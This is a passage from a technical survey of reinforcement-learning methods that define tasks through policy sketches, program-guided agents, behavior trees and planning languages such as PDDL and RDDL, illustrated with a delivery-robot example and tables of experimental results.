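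Panov and Skrynnik (2018), in *Automatic formation of the structure of abstract machines in hierarchical reinforcement learning*, used a learning algorithm to build the abstract machines as well, while a simulated magnetic arm practiced stacking three and four cubes. An agent using these machines learned to stack five cubes much faster than one using ordinary Q-learning. The experiments were preliminary and used a simplified way of combining the machines.

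In 2006, Pham wrote that DTGolog had limited popularity, especially outside logic research, partly because there were few real applications and few robots that could run it without much extra software. Golog itself remained in use in robotics. *Logic-based Robot Control in Highly Dynamic Domains* describes Readylog, a Golog dialect with decision-theoretic planning that Ferrein and Lakemeyer used for soccer and service robots.

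A more recent thesis, *Towards Bridging the Gap Between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (Hofmann, 2023), deals with details that such programs usually leave out. For example, a robot's camera may need time to start up, so the robot has to turn it on before reaching the object it will pick up. Hofmann's methods add such steps to an abstract program automatically. The more general method handles any Golog program with timing constraints but scales poorly, while a more restricted one scales better.

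Some methods outside these languages also fix a task's structure and learn the rest. Policy sketches name the sub-tasks in order, and behavior trees can include learned nodes. The kitchen robot that Wagh and colleagues tested in 2026 combined fixed structure and learning in a similar way, and a learner that included Q_e would have had an incentive not to leave drawers open.

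## Agents that follow policy sketches and task programs

Unlike an ALisp program, which defines its subroutines and leaves some choice points to the learner, a policy sketch only names its sub-tasks and lists them in order. The learner has to work out what the names mean. *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2016) introduced sketches for agents that learn many related tasks at once. Program-guided agents, which came later, follow instructions that can also contain conditions and loops.

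### Sub-tasks known only by name

One of the test environments is a crafting game on a grid, inspired by Minecraft. Two of its ten sketches are:

- Make a plank: get wood, use toolshed
- Make a stick: get wood, use workbench

The learner receives "get wood" as an arbitrary symbol, with no information about what wood looks like or when the sub-task is complete. The symbol indicates only that both tasks begin with the same sub-task, and the learner receives a reward only when it has made the right object.

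Each symbol b has its own sub-policy π_b, a small neural network shared by all tasks that use b. At every step, the sub-policy picks either an ordinary action or a special STOP action, which passes control to the next symbol's sub-policy.

The symbols get their meaning from being shared across tasks. If making the plank were the only task, the first sub-policy could complete it alone and the second could do nothing. But a "get wood" policy that also used the toolshed would turn the wood into a plank and leave none for the stick, so training on both tasks pushes the learner toward the intended split.

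### One critic per task and a curriculum

The learning method is an actor-critic algorithm. The critic c estimates the return from a state, and the learner makes an action more likely if the actual return q was higher than the estimate. For a step that sub-policy π_b took during task τ, the change to the sub-policy's weights is proportional to

∇ log π_b(a | s) × (q − c_τ(s))

The subscript τ means that every task has its own critic. Suppose the delivery robot shares a "fetch" policy between a dock task, which usually returns 0.8 from a given state, and a harder charging task, which usually returns 0.2. A return of 0.5 is below the usual return on the first task and above it on the second, so separate critics give differences of −0.3 and +0.3. If a single critic estimated 0.5 for both tasks, the difference would be zero and the robot would learn nothing from either run. In the crafting game,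 a critic that ignored both the task and the state led to less than half the performance of the full critic after three million episodes.

Training also follows a curriculum. The agent starts with the shortest sketches and practices tasks more often if its average reward on them is low. When the average reward on every current task reaches 0.8 out of 1, the maximum sketch length rises by one. Getting a gem takes five sub-tasks, and the first four are the same as for making an axe. The agent can usually make an axe by the time it first tries for a gem, so it gets plenty of practice at the fifth sub-task, "use axe".

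### Results on old and new sketches

Andreas and colleagues compared the method with three alternatives in the crafting game: a single policy that received the whole sketch as an input, a separate policy for each task, and option-critic, which looks for useful sub-tasks without a sketch. For the tests on new tasks, they held out two four-step tasks, making a bed and making an axe. The table shows how often each method completed its tasks.

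| Method | All tasks trained together | New task with a sketch | New task without a sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared sub-policies | 89% | 77% | 76% |
| Sketch as an input | 49% | 1% | – |
| Option-critic | 47% | – | 42% |
| Separate policies | 44% | – | 1% |

In the middle column, the agent ran its sub-policies in the new order without further training. The axe was an easier test than the bed because the agent had already practiced the axe's whole sequence as part of getting a gem. In the last column, the agent had to find a suitable sequence of sub-policies by trial and error.

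The other two environments were a maze of rooms with locked doors and a narrow, winding path for a simulated four-legged robot. Their sketches were lists of directions, such as "left, down". The robot had to learn to walk by controlling its joints, and it also received small rewards for progress along the path. In both environments, the shared sub-policies eventually earned high rewards on all tasks and did much better on average than the alternatives.

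### The case for and against meaningless symbols

Jothimurugan and colleagues, who introduced SPECTRL, object that the symbols in a sketch have no meaning, except that equal symbols stand for the same sub-task. A compiler therefore cannot turn a sketch into a reward, and the user has to supply the reward separately. Like a partial program, a sketch cannot correct a faulty reward. If the delivery robot is rewarded even without a parcel, its "fetch" policy can learn to stop immediately.

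Andreas and colleagues regard the lack of definitions as an advantage. A sketch requires no changes to the environment or its reward, and people without technical training can write one. A SPECTRL user has to write a function that measures how far the robot is from the shelf, while someone writing a sketch only has to name the step.

This reply works best when the final result is easy to check, as in a game where a program can check the agent's inventory for a plank. It is less convincing for the delivery robot, because the walkway rule is the hardest part of that task to express as a reward. Sketches also need several tasks whose sketches share names, whereas a SPECTRL formula works for a single task.

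### Programs with conditions and loops

A sketch cannot express "if there is a river, build a bridge". Sun, Wu and Lim (2020), in *Program Guided Agent*, therefore replaced the list with a program. In a similar language, the job of emptying both shelves might be:

```
while parcels_left():
    if stocked(A):
        collect(A)
    else:
        collect(B)
    deliver(dock)
```

SPECTRL has neither the loop nor the condition. The agent that runs such a program has three parts:

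- The interpreter is ordinary code that keeps track of the current line. It sends each condition to the perception module and each sub-task to the policy.
- The perception module is a neural network that answers queries such as "stocked(A)" with yes or no, based on the current state. It learns from examples with correct answers.
- The policy is a neural network that carries out every kind of sub-task, and it learns by reinforcement learning.

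The policy receives each sub-task as ten numbers that encode the type of action, the material and the coordinates. A second network converts these into a scale γ and a shift β for each feature e that the policy computes from the state, and the policy uses γe + β in place of e. This can strengthen the features relevant to the sub-task and suppress others. The completion rate was 94.0% with this method and 88.6% when the sub-task was added to the policy's inputs instead.

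During training, the agent gets a reward of 1 for completing an entire program and nothing for individual sub-tasks. The training programs vary in length, so the agent can learn from the easy ones first.

### Programs and natural-language instructions

Sun and colleagues tested the agent in another Minecraft-like grid world. They generated 4,000 programs for training, 500 similar ones for testing, and 500 harder ones that were about twice as long and had more branches. Annotators translated the programs into English. Most of the competing agents used a single network to read the whole instruction and choose actions, without an interpreter.

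| Agent | Instructions | Similar length | About twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | English | 54.9% | 32.4% |
| Transformer | English | 52.5% | 38.2% |
| LSTM | Program | 56.7% | 38.8% |
| Tree-shaped network | Program | 50.1% | 42.2% |
| Transformer | Program | 49.4% | 40.9% |
| Program-guided agent | Program | 94.0% | 91.8% |

The single networks did about as well with programs as with English on instructions of similar length, and somewhat better with programs on longer ones. Most of the program-guided agent's advantage therefore came from running the program with an interpreter. The single networks received the correct answer to every query, even during testing, while the program-guided agent had to predict the answers, so better perception cannot explain its advantage. The program-guided agent did almost as well when it saw the world as color images, completing 93.2% of the programs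 of similar length and 91.4% of the longer ones.

Some English instructions were ambiguous. One was to place an iron and repeat four times, followed by a condition for selling gold. The original program placed five irons and checked the condition once, but the instruction could also mean placing one iron and checking the condition four times. The results do not show how many failures came from such sentences. The networks given English instructions were also tiny by current standards, with at most 2.6 million parameters, so their results are weak evidence of what today's language models could do.

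*ProTo* (2021) replaces an interpreter made of fixed rules with a transformer that learns to execute programs. It outperformed the program-guided agent on tasks of the same kind.

### What the user supplies and what goes wrong

| | Policy sketches | Program-guided agent | SPECTRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| For each task | List of names, reward | Program | Formula |
| For each environment | Set of names | Sub-tasks, queries with correct answers, checks for completion | Margin for each basic test |
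| Training tasks | Several with shared names | 4,000 programs in the experiments | One |

The program-guided agent needs the completion checks because its policy has no STOP action. Its eight actions are four moves plus mining, placing, building and selling.

These checks give its sub-task names a fixed meaning, so the names are grounded, unlike those in a sketch. In the DIRL paper, Jothimurugan and colleagues cite the program-guided agent as evidence that defining the sub-tasks, for example with a reward for completing each one, speeds up learning more than sketches do. The experiments don't establish this, because the agent was rewarded only for completing whole programs and wasn't compared with a sketch learner.

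When the perception module gives a wrong answer, the interpreter takes the wrong branch, and even a perfect policy cannot correct the error. If the delivery robot's module wrongly reports that shelf A is stocked, the robot goes to an empty shelf and may wait there indefinitely, because "collect(A)" never finishes. Even if each answer has a 99% chance of being correct, a program that depends on ten independent answers gets all of them right only about 90% of the time.

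Agents can also fail at individual sub-tasks. In the grid world, the program-guided agent failed most often at going to a square near the edge of the map or placing something there. Sketch learners can have a more serious problem. Their curriculum adds longer tasks only after performance on the worst current task reaches the threshold, so one short task that the agent cannot learn would keep it from ever trying the longer ones.

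Agents can also fail by doing sub-tasks in the wrong order. *E-MAPP* (2022) extends program guidance to teams of agents whose sub-tasks can run in parallel. It stops the program as soon as an agent completes a sub-task that the program does not currently allow. A sketch learner cannot make this check because it has no definition of when a sub-task is complete.

### Generating the program

Writing a program for every task takes a lot of work, especially when the agent sees only part of the world and the program needs a branch for whatever might be hidden. In *Program Synthesis Guided Reinforcement Learning for Partially Observed Environments*, Yang, Inala and colleagues (2021) had the agent generate its own programs. The user states only the goal, such as having a gem. A neural network predicts three possible versions of the hidden map, and a solver looks for a sequence of sub-tasks that reaches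 the goal in as many of them as possible. After 20 steps, the agent repeats the process with what it has seen since.

In a crafting game where the agent saw only nearby squares, this method succeeded on 70% of tasks, compared with 76% when the agent received a correct program and 22% for a learner without programs. Success fell to 42% when the agent made the most favorable assumption about the hidden areas instead of predicting them. The user still has to define every sub-task once, by stating what must be true before and after it. For example, "get wood" adds one wood to the inventory and removes one from an area the agent can reach.

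In several systems from 2026, a language model writes the list of sub-tasks. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) requires names in a fixed "verb + noun" form, such as "grasp object". *Skill-Latent Rewards* (2026) has the model propose several lists, trains an agent with each, and keeps the list that yields the highest average return. A second model compares the current image with the text of each sub-goal to identify the active one. In *STO-RL* (2026), the language model also assigns every state to exactly one sub-task, for example on a 4×12 grid with a cliff.

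Such models capture the general meaning of "pick up the key", but an agent still has to connect the words to its own environment. The learner in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) receives goal names through a pretrained language encoder, but has to learn what each goal involves by interacting with the game Craftax. According to *Learning Affordances at Inference-Time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), robot models that accept any instruction do well on short commands like those in their training data but often struggle with long, open-ended ones, so dividing up the task remains useful.

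In *CaPtain* (2026), a vision-language model writes Python code with conditions, loops and retries around calls to cameras and robot controls, receives the results, and writes more code. Reinforcement learning then trains this model, whereas Sun and colleagues trained the policy that carried out a given program.

### Learning and testing what the names mean

*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* learns the meanings of symbols from a fixed set of labeled trajectories, then uses them to calculate its own rewards for new reward machines. For each symbol, it also learns two functions that estimate how close a state is to making the symbol true and to making it false. It combines their values with maximums and minimums, as SPECTRL does with margins, so ten functions are enough to cover the roughly 4.3 billion distinct logical formulas over five symbols. The combined values are approximate, because an agent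 next to a red circle and a blue triangle may still be far from a red triangle. Such errors can slow learning but don't change the best policy, since the values serve only as potentials for reward shaping.

In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up three boxes in order, although no training trajectory showed it handling more than one. The agent learned the task, while methods that learned whole tasks from the same data failed. One of these methods predicted task rewards directly, and its policies scored well by its own predictions but close to zero by the true labels.

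In *SUN*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) check for this kind of mismatch before training. Their system, Kuafu, has a language model write a program for a robot arm as a series of stages, each made of geometric relations such as "the gripper is aligned with the handle". A compiler turns each relation into an objective for a controller, a completion test and a cost for reinforcement learning. The controller then tries the program in simulation, and a separate test, fixed before the model writes the program, checks the physical result. If the program reports success but the result fails the separate test, Wang and colleagues call this a false completion, and the language model must revise the program.

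Of 45 first drafts across nine tasks, 29 passed, and revision fixed 14 of the other 16. The most common mistakes were reversing directions and confusing parallel with perpendicular. For the drawer-opening task, the separate test measures how far the drawer has moved. A gap in such a test would go unnoticed, as with InterEvolve's fixed tests.

Even with an accepted program, agents trained by reinforcement learning on its reward alone succeeded in 0% of runs, often because they satisfied a condition on the gripper's orientation while moving away from the target. Imitating the controller's successful runs gave 9.4% success, or 24.8% when the policy was also given the current stage. Kuafu combined stage-by-stage imitation with small corrections learned from the program's reward, and reached 82.0%. Replacing that reward with a sparse one reduced success to 35.7%, and three of the nine tasks then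 failed completely.

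## Behavior trees as controllers and as task specifications

A program-guided agent may wait forever at an empty shelf. A behavior tree avoids this by rechecking its conditions many times a second and by letting a sub-task report failure. Game programmers developed behavior trees to control characters, and roboticists adopted them later. According to *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Iovino, Scukins and colleagues, 2020), it is unclear who had the idea first, because much of the early discussion took place in blog posts and conference talks.

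In reinforcement learning, a behavior tree can either control the agent, which then learns only some of the tree's nodes, or evaluate the agent's trajectory to supply the reward.

### Nodes and ticks

The root of a controlling tree sends out a signal, called a tick, at a fixed frequency. A node runs only when a tick reaches it, and it immediately returns success, failure or running to its parent. Colledanchise and Ögren (2017), in *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI*, describe these main types of node:

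- A condition tests something about the world and returns success or failure.
- An action carries out a command. It returns running while the command is under way.
- A sequence ticks its children in order and stops at the first one that returns failure or running. It succeeds only if all of them succeed.
- A fallback ticks its children in order and stops at the first one that returns success or running. It fails only if all of them fail.
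- A parallel node ticks all N children at once. It succeeds if at least M of them succeed, and fails if more than N − M fail.

The delivery robot could use this tree, in which a question mark indicates a condition and all driving routines avoid the walkway:

```
Fallback
    parcel at dock?
    Sequence
        Fallback
            carrying?
            fetch from A
            fetch from B
        Fallback
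            at dock?
            drive to dock
        put down parcel
```

The table shows six ticks from one run, with the results in the order in which the leaves return them.

| Situation | Results | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Start | parcel at dock: failure; carrying: failure; fetch from A: running | Drives to A |
| Shelf A is empty | parcel at dock: failure; carrying: failure; fetch from A: failure; fetch from B: running | Drives to B |
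| Robot has a parcel | parcel at dock: failure; carrying: success; at dock: failure; drive to dock: running | Drives to the dock |
| Parcel falls off | parcel at dock: failure; carrying: failure; fetch from A: failure; fetch from B: running | Returns to B |
| Robot reaches the dock with a new parcel | parcel at dock: failure; carrying: success; at dock: success; put down: running | Puts it down |
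| Parcel is at the dock | parcel at dock: success | Nothing |

When the parcel falls off, "drive to dock" stops because it no longer receives ticks. The designer does not have to write a rule for dropping a parcel on the way to the dock. In a finite automaton, each such switch between actions is a separate transition, and n actions can require up to n² of them.

Constant re-checking can also cause problems. After the robot finds shelf A empty, "fetch from A" has to keep returning failure, or the next tick would send the robot back there. Iovino and colleagues describe a similar problem with a robot that follows waypoints. If the tree tests whether the robot has reached the first waypoint by measuring its distance from it, the test becomes false again as soon as the robot moves on to the second. Designers can avoid this by using nodes with memory, which skip children that have already finished,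 but these nodes do not detect when finished work is later undone.

### Trees with learned nodes

If the designer cannot program "fetch from A", the robot can learn it. The tree is then much like a partial program. *Improving the Performance of Backward Chained Behavior Trees that use Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes learning in a leaf, learning in an inner node that chooses among its children, and learning the structure of the tree.

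*A Framework for Constrained and Adaptive Behavior-Based Agents* (Pereira and Engel, 2015) tested the first two in a simulated burning building. In each room, the agent had to save any victim, put out any fire and then leave. When the tree fixed this order and the agent learned only which extinguisher suited which fire, it chose the right kind of behavior every time. When it also had to learn the order, it chose correctly 97% to 99% of the time, since learning the order takes some trial and error.

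Nodes that learn separately can undo each other's progress. Rietz, Kartašev and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees*, studied a simulated warehouse robot that had to move to an item, grasp it, move to a goal and place it there, while avoiding a forklift. Its "move" controller was rewarded for getting closer to its destination but not for holding on to the item. Whenever it dropped the item, the tree switched back to "grasp".

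Their remedy gives each node a set of states that its controller must not leave. The set contains every state in which the tree runs that node or a later one, plus the states in which the whole task is complete. By an earlier theorem, the tree completes its task in finite time if every controller stays inside its set and finishes its own part within a time limit.

To enforce this, the robot learns a function Q(x, u) that estimates whether it can stay inside the set after taking action u in state x. If l(x) indicates whether x is in the set and x′ is the next state, the learning target is

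(1 − γ) l(x) + γ min[l(x), max Q(x′, u′)]

where the maximum is over the next action u′. The minimum makes a future violation count against an action taken now. During training and afterwards, the controller may choose only actions whose estimate is high enough. In a simpler test, the agent could step onto a slope from which it would inevitably slide into a forbidden area. A rule that looked only one step ahead would have allowed this, but the learned estimate ruled it out.

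Rietz and colleagues tested the warehouse controllers in 1,000 random episodes:

| Training | Success | Episodes in which the robot lost the item |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 78% | 54.6% |
| Penalty for undoing progress | 83% | 13.8% |
| No constraints in training, constraints added afterwards | 44% | 0.2% |
| Constraints throughout | 93% | 0% |

Adding the constraints only after training did the most harm because the controllers had learned to rely on actions they could no longer take. Constraints also sped up learning. The "place" controller needed about 13 million steps with them and 22 million without, because the constraints removed the need to explore ways of dropping the item too early.

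The learned estimate does not guarantee safety. Even with constraints throughout, the robot violated the forklift condition in 19% of episodes. The method also leaves part of the handover problem unsolved. The constraints allow a delivery robot to pick up a parcel and stop in the tight corner beside shelf A, because doing so undoes nothing.

### Trees that score a trajectory

In the second use, the tree does not choose actions. Schirmer, Singh and colleagues, in *Temporal Behavior Trees*, introduced a language of this kind to explain how a recorded trajectory satisfies or violates a specification. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026), in *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, adapted it to train agents, in a system called TBTCL. Their grammar is

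T ::= Leaf(φ) | Seq(T₁, T₂) | Par_M(T₁, …, T_k) | Fback(T₁, …, T_k) | Kleene(n, T)

Each leaf holds a formula φ in signal temporal logic, which has operators such as "eventually" and "always" and can set time limits. Every formula has a margin, as in SPECTRL. "Eventually" takes the largest margin over time and "always" the smallest. The other nodes combine the margins of their children:

- Seq cuts the trajectory in two, scores the first part with T₁ and the second with T₂, and keeps the smaller score. It uses the cut that makes this score highest.
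- Par_M scores every child on the same trajectory and returns the M-th largest score.
- Fback returns the best score that any child achieves on any final stretch of the trajectory.
- Kleene(n, T) cuts the trajectory into n + 1 pieces, scores each with T and keeps the lowest score, again using the best cuts.

The delivery task becomes

Par₂(Seq(Fback(eventually at_A, eventually at_B), eventually at_dock), always off_walkway)

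Fallback and sequence nodes behave differently in a controller than in a task specification. In a controller, a fallback tries shelf B only after shelf A fails, but in a specification it accepts either shelf. A controller's sequence rechecks its earlier children at every tick, whereas a specification's sequence evaluates each part of the trajectory once. If the robot loses the parcel on the way to the dock, this specification won't detect the loss unless the last leaf also tests for the parcel.

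To see how Seq finds its cut, suppose a robot starts at the dock, visits a shelf and comes back:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf margin | −4 | −2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −1 | −3 |
| Dock margin | 0.8 | −1 | −3 | −2 | −0.5 | 0.3 |

A cut after step 1 gives a best shelf margin of −2 in the first part and a best dock margin of 0.3 in the second, so its score is −2. A cut after step 2 scores 0.1, and one after step 3 scores 0.3, the highest possible. The dock margin of 0.8 at the start doesn't raise the score, because no cut puts it after the shelf visit. Trying every cut takes a lot of computation for long trajectories, especially when sequences and repetitions are nested.

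A behavior tree can express "reach at least three of these five targets" as a single node, Par₃, with five "eventually" leaves. If their margins are 0.4, 0.2, −0.1, −0.6 and −3, the score is the third-highest margin, −0.1, so the robot has narrowly missed its third target. A SPECTRL formula that listed every order in which the robot could reach three of the five targets would need 60 branches.

The repetition node is similarly compact. If T describes one delivery, Kleene(4, T) requires five. The original language had a node for "up to n repetitions", which Krsmanović and Finkbeiner replaced because an agent could satisfy it trivially. The new node still fixes the number of repetitions in advance, so it cannot express "keep delivering until the shelf is empty".

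### A dense reward and two corrections

At each step t, TBTCL computes Φ_t, the score of the tree on the trajectory so far. The main reward is the change in this score:

α(γ_s Φ_t − Φ_{t−1})

Here α sets the scale and γ_s is a discount factor. The reward has the form of potential-based shaping, and its discounted sum over N steps is α(γ_sᴺ Φ_N − Φ₀). In ordinary shaping, the final potential should be zero so that it cannot change the task. In this case, the final potential is the score of the whole run, which the agent is supposed to maximize.

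Safety rules need a correction because a violation cannot be undone. If the delivery robot has been 0.2 meters inside the walkway, the margin of "always off_walkway" can never rise above −0.2. Once the rest of the task scores above −0.2, nothing the robot does can raise the tree's score, and staying at the same depth inside the walkway does not lower it. TBTCL therefore subtracts β times the depth of the current violation at every step. With β = 0.5, ten steps at a depth of 0.2 meters subtract 1 point in total.

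Parallel nodes need a correction because their scores don't always reflect progress. In the example with five targets, the score depends only on the third-best margin, so a robot that moves closer to the fourth-best target gets no reward until that target becomes one of its best three. TBTCL adds a second shaping reward whose potential is λ times the sum of all the children's scores. It sets this potential to zero at the end of the run, so that partial progress can guide the agent without changing the final comparison between runs.

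### What the return says about success

Let U be the final score times αγ_sᴺ, minus the accumulated safety penalties. Apart from a constant that depends on the starting state, U is the return of the run. A run that fails the specification has U ≤ 0, and a successful run has at most U*, the highest value any run can reach. The average of U therefore cannot exceed U* times the probability of success, which gives

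P(success) ≥ E[U] / U*

The bound can be very loose. In the earlier example of two aisles, the average margin was 0.72 in the wide aisle and 0.19 in the narrow one. If the best possible margin is 0.9, the bound guarantees 80% success in the wide aisle, which is the true rate. In the narrow aisle, it guarantees only 21%, although the robot succeeds there 95% of the time. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner also acknowledge that maximizing U, like maximizing any margin, does not necessarily maximize the chance of success.

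The problem does not arise when nothing is random, the agent has finitely many actions, and a run with positive U exists from every starting state. Under these conditions, a policy with the highest return always satisfies the specification.

### A curriculum and a diagnosis from the same tree

TBTCL trains one policy on parts of the tree before training it on the whole tree. Each leaf becomes a stage. In a sequence, the second child's stages unlock after the first child's. A parallel node adds a joint stage that unlocks once M of its children are ready, a fallback needs only one child, and a repetition node adds one repetition at a time. For the delivery robot, the stages would include reaching a shelf, reaching the dock and avoiding the walkway, followed by the whole task. The agent completes a stage when its average margin over the last 80 episodes exceeds 0.05 or its success rate reaches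 80%.

DIRL trains its dock policy from the states in which the robot arrives at the shelf. TBTCL's dock stage instead scores runs that begin from the ordinary starting state, so the robot practices moving from arrival to docking only when it trains on a larger part of the behavior tree.

The cuts that produce the score also show where a run was weakest. In the six-step example, the shelf leaf scored 0.6 and the dock leaf 0.3, so the dock visit limited the score. TBTCL collects these results over many runs. If training stalls and one leaf is often the weakest, TBTCL temporarily trains on that leaf alone.

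### Results on six tasks

Krsmanović and Finkbeiner tested four tasks on a small grid and two on a plane where the agent controls its acceleration. "Patrol" means visiting red and then blue three times, and "avoid" means reaching a goal while staying clear of obstacles or hazards. They trained each method for two million steps with 20 random seeds.

| Method | Grid: reach | Grid: red, then blue | Grid: patrol | Grid: avoid | Plane: reach | Plane: avoid |
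|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBTCL | 100% | 100% | 99% | 85% | 100% | 64% |
| Margin reward, no curriculum | 100% | 100% | 100% | 74% | 100% | 0% |
| LDBA (reward from an automaton) | 100% | 95% | 40% | 45% | 70% | 14% |
| AGCL (automaton curriculum, pass/fail reward) | 100% | 50% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRL with a sparse reward | 100% | 0% | 0% | 38% | 24% | 0% |
| Reward for success only | 100% | 2% | 0% | 38% | 24% | 0% |

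TBTCL outperformed the plain margin reward only on the two "avoid" tasks. On the plane, its success rate fell from 64% to 37% without the curriculum and to zero without the safety correction. On the grid, a collision ended the run before the safety penalty could apply, so the improvement from 74% to 85% came from the curriculum.

The SPECTRL row is weak evidence about SPECTRL itself, because SPECTRL's compiler produces a shaped reward that was essential in the original experiments. The grid tasks are also easy in one respect, because the agent never has to remember which sub-task it is on. It sees only its position, but it can complete both "red, then blue" and "patrol" by circling through the two squares.

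No task tested fallbacks or choices such as three targets out of five, which are among the language's most distinctive features. The correction for parallel nodes was also off in the main experiments, because TBTCL by default applies it only when no child is a safety rule. Turning it on raised success on the "avoid" tasks to 89% and 70%, but the gain is within the variation between seeds.

The diagnosis was informative but had little effect on training. On the plane's "avoid" task, eight of the 20 trained agents succeeded at least 90% of the time and two never succeeded. For 12 agents, the most common weak point was the hazard rule. TBTCL could not make agents practice this rule because it redirects training only to leaves that are not safety rules. Removing the redirection changed the success rate from 64% to 60% on the plane and from 85% to 86% on the grid.

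The designer also has to choose weights again. On the plane, the success rate rose from 20% to 72% as β went from 0.1 to 1. The discount γ_s mattered even more. The theory matches the learner's objective exactly when γ_s equals the learning algorithm's own discount, 0.995, but the agent never succeeded with that setting. The 64% result used γ_s = 1.

Temporal Behavior Trees can also help an agent learn from flawed demonstrations. *Trace Repair for Temporal Behavior Trees* (Schirmer, Schitz and colleagues, 2025) looks for the smallest change to a trajectory that makes it satisfy the tree while obeying a model of how the robot moves. For example, if the task is to reach two of three goals and a demonstration fails, the repair can bend its path toward the two goals it nearly reached. *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Temporal Behavior Tree-Guided Trajectory Repair* (Puranic, Baras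 and colleagues, 2026) then rewards an agent for moving closer to the repaired paths. With two simulated robots, this method and an expert-designed reward both achieved 100% success, but the repaired paths reduced the rate of penalties for hitting obstacles by 47%. The reward for moving closer to the repaired paths ignores where the obstacles are in the current layout, so a path that was safe in one layout can mislead the agent in another.

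### Trees that mask actions

A tree can also restrict the agent's actions while it supplies the reward. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues, May 2026) uses the language model GPT-5 to fill in a template for such trees. For each sub-task, GPT-5 writes a test for completion, a test for being near the relevant object, and two action masks, which are lists of allowed actions. The tree gives a reward when a test becomes true and a penalty when it becomes false again. If the agent loses a key, for example, the tree returns to the earlier sub-task and restores its masks.

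One of the environments is LockedRoom, a grid where the agent must open a door, take a key from the room behind it, unlock a second door and reach a goal. The agent has seven actions: turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, drop, toggle and "done". On the way to the first door, the mask allows only turning and going forward, so the agent doesn't waste time trying to pick things up in empty corridors. Next to the door, the mask allows only turning and toggling.

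In LockedRoom, agents with masks succeeded at least 80% of the time on average, compared with at most 70% for those without. In a task where a robot arm had to move a block to one of two targets, agents rewarded only once for each sub-task almost never succeeded, while agents trained with trees that responded to lost progress succeeded more than 60% of the time. Agents without masks sometimes did better on this task, which Potteiger and colleagues attribute to the masks blocking better solutions.

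Mistakes in the tree can mislead the agent or make the task impossible. GPT-5's first test for opening the door in LockedRoom checked only whether the door was "open". When the agent stands in the doorway, the environment marks the door as hidden, so the test would have become false and the agent would have received a penalty for walking through. Potteiger and colleagues caught this with Z3, a solver that searches a formal model of the environment for trajectories that violate given conditions. They sent the failure back to GPT-5, which corrected the test.

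These checks cover trajectories of 25 steps, whereas a LockedRoom episode can last 190. If the solver finds no counterexample within 15 minutes, the system treats the test as correct, though no check in the experiments took that long. For the robot arm, the solver used only a simplified model of the physics.

The solver's conditions also cover only the tests, not the masks. If the test for being near the door became true two squares away instead of one, the agent would switch to the second mask too early and could turn and toggle but not take the last step forward. The test could still pass the solver's checks, because the agent is always within two squares of the door just before it opens. An agent can sometimes overcome a badly chosen reward by exploring, but no amount of training would fix this error, because the mask blocks a step the agent needs to take.

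## Planning languages as definitions of learning tasks

Potteiger and colleagues could check GPT-5's trees because they had a formal model of the environment. Researchers in automated planning have written such models since the 1970s, so that a program called a planner can search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Their languages can also define tasks for agents that learn by trial and error. Unlike a SPECTRL formula, which describes only what the agent should achieve, a planning language also describes what the agent's actions do.

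### One action in PDDL

The standard language is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, defined it for a competition between planners. They wanted it to express only the "physics" of a domain, meaning which actions are possible and what they change, without any advice on which ones to use. For the delivery robot, picking up a parcel might look like this:

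```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?p - parcel ?s - shelf)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?s) (at ?p ?s) (gripper-empty))
  :effect (and (carrying ?p)
               (not (at ?p ?s))
               (not (gripper-empty))))
```

The parameters are placeholders, so with ten parcels and two shelves this one definition covers 20 concrete actions. The precondition must be true before the robot can take the action, and the effect lists what changes. Everything else stays as it was, so picking up a parcel does not move the robot.

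A separate problem file lists the objects, the facts true at the start, and a goal such as `(:goal (at parcel1 dock))`. Any fact missing from the starting list counts as false. A planner could use the two files to work out the plan "drive to A, pick up parcel1, drive to the dock, put down parcel1".

The goal is a test on the final state, so it cannot directly express "never enter the walkway". To enforce this rule, the user can leave out every driving action that crosses the walkway, or add a fact "has entered the walkway" that stays true once set and require it to be false at the end. The original language has no probabilities. According to the timeline in pyRDDLGym's *RDDL Lab AAAI 2024 Part 1* (2024), later versions added numbers, constraints on whole trajectories and preferences, and a variant called PPDDL added probabilistic effects.

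### A whole decision process in RDDL

RDDL, the Relational Dynamic Influence Diagram Language, dates from 2010. Its designer, Sanner (2014), in *Introduction to Planning Domain Modeling in RDDL*, lists what it can model, including simultaneous actions, hidden information and events that the agent does not cause. An RDDL user writes an expression for the next value of each state variable, instead of a list of effects for each action:

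```
carrying' =
    if (carrying) then ~put-down
    else if (pick-up ^ exists_{?s : shelf} [robot-at(?s) ^ stocked(?s)])
        then Bernoulli(0.9)
    else false;
```

The apostrophe marks the value at the next step, `~` means "not", and `^` means "and". `Bernoulli(0.9)` is true with probability 0.9, so the gripper misses one time in ten. A similar expression for `stocked` could give an empty shelf a 5% chance of a new parcel at every step, whatever the robot does. In the original PDDL, by contrast, only an action can change a fact.

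The reward is one more expression, in which true counts as 1 and false as 0:

```
reward = 10 * (carrying ^ put-down ^ at-dock) - W * on-walkway;
```

pyRDDLGym's *RDDL Language Description* describes two more blocks. One lists the objects and the values that never change, and the other gives the starting state, the length of a run and the discount factor. Together, the three blocks define a full Markov decision process. If the user also declares observation variables, the agent sees only those variables.

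This completeness requires the user to know probabilities such as 0.9 and to choose the penalty W again. The reward can depend only on the current step, so the state has to store whatever the task needs to remember, here in the variable `carrying`. A PDDL goal needs no weights, but it cannot express how much risk or delay is acceptable.

### From a description to a simulator

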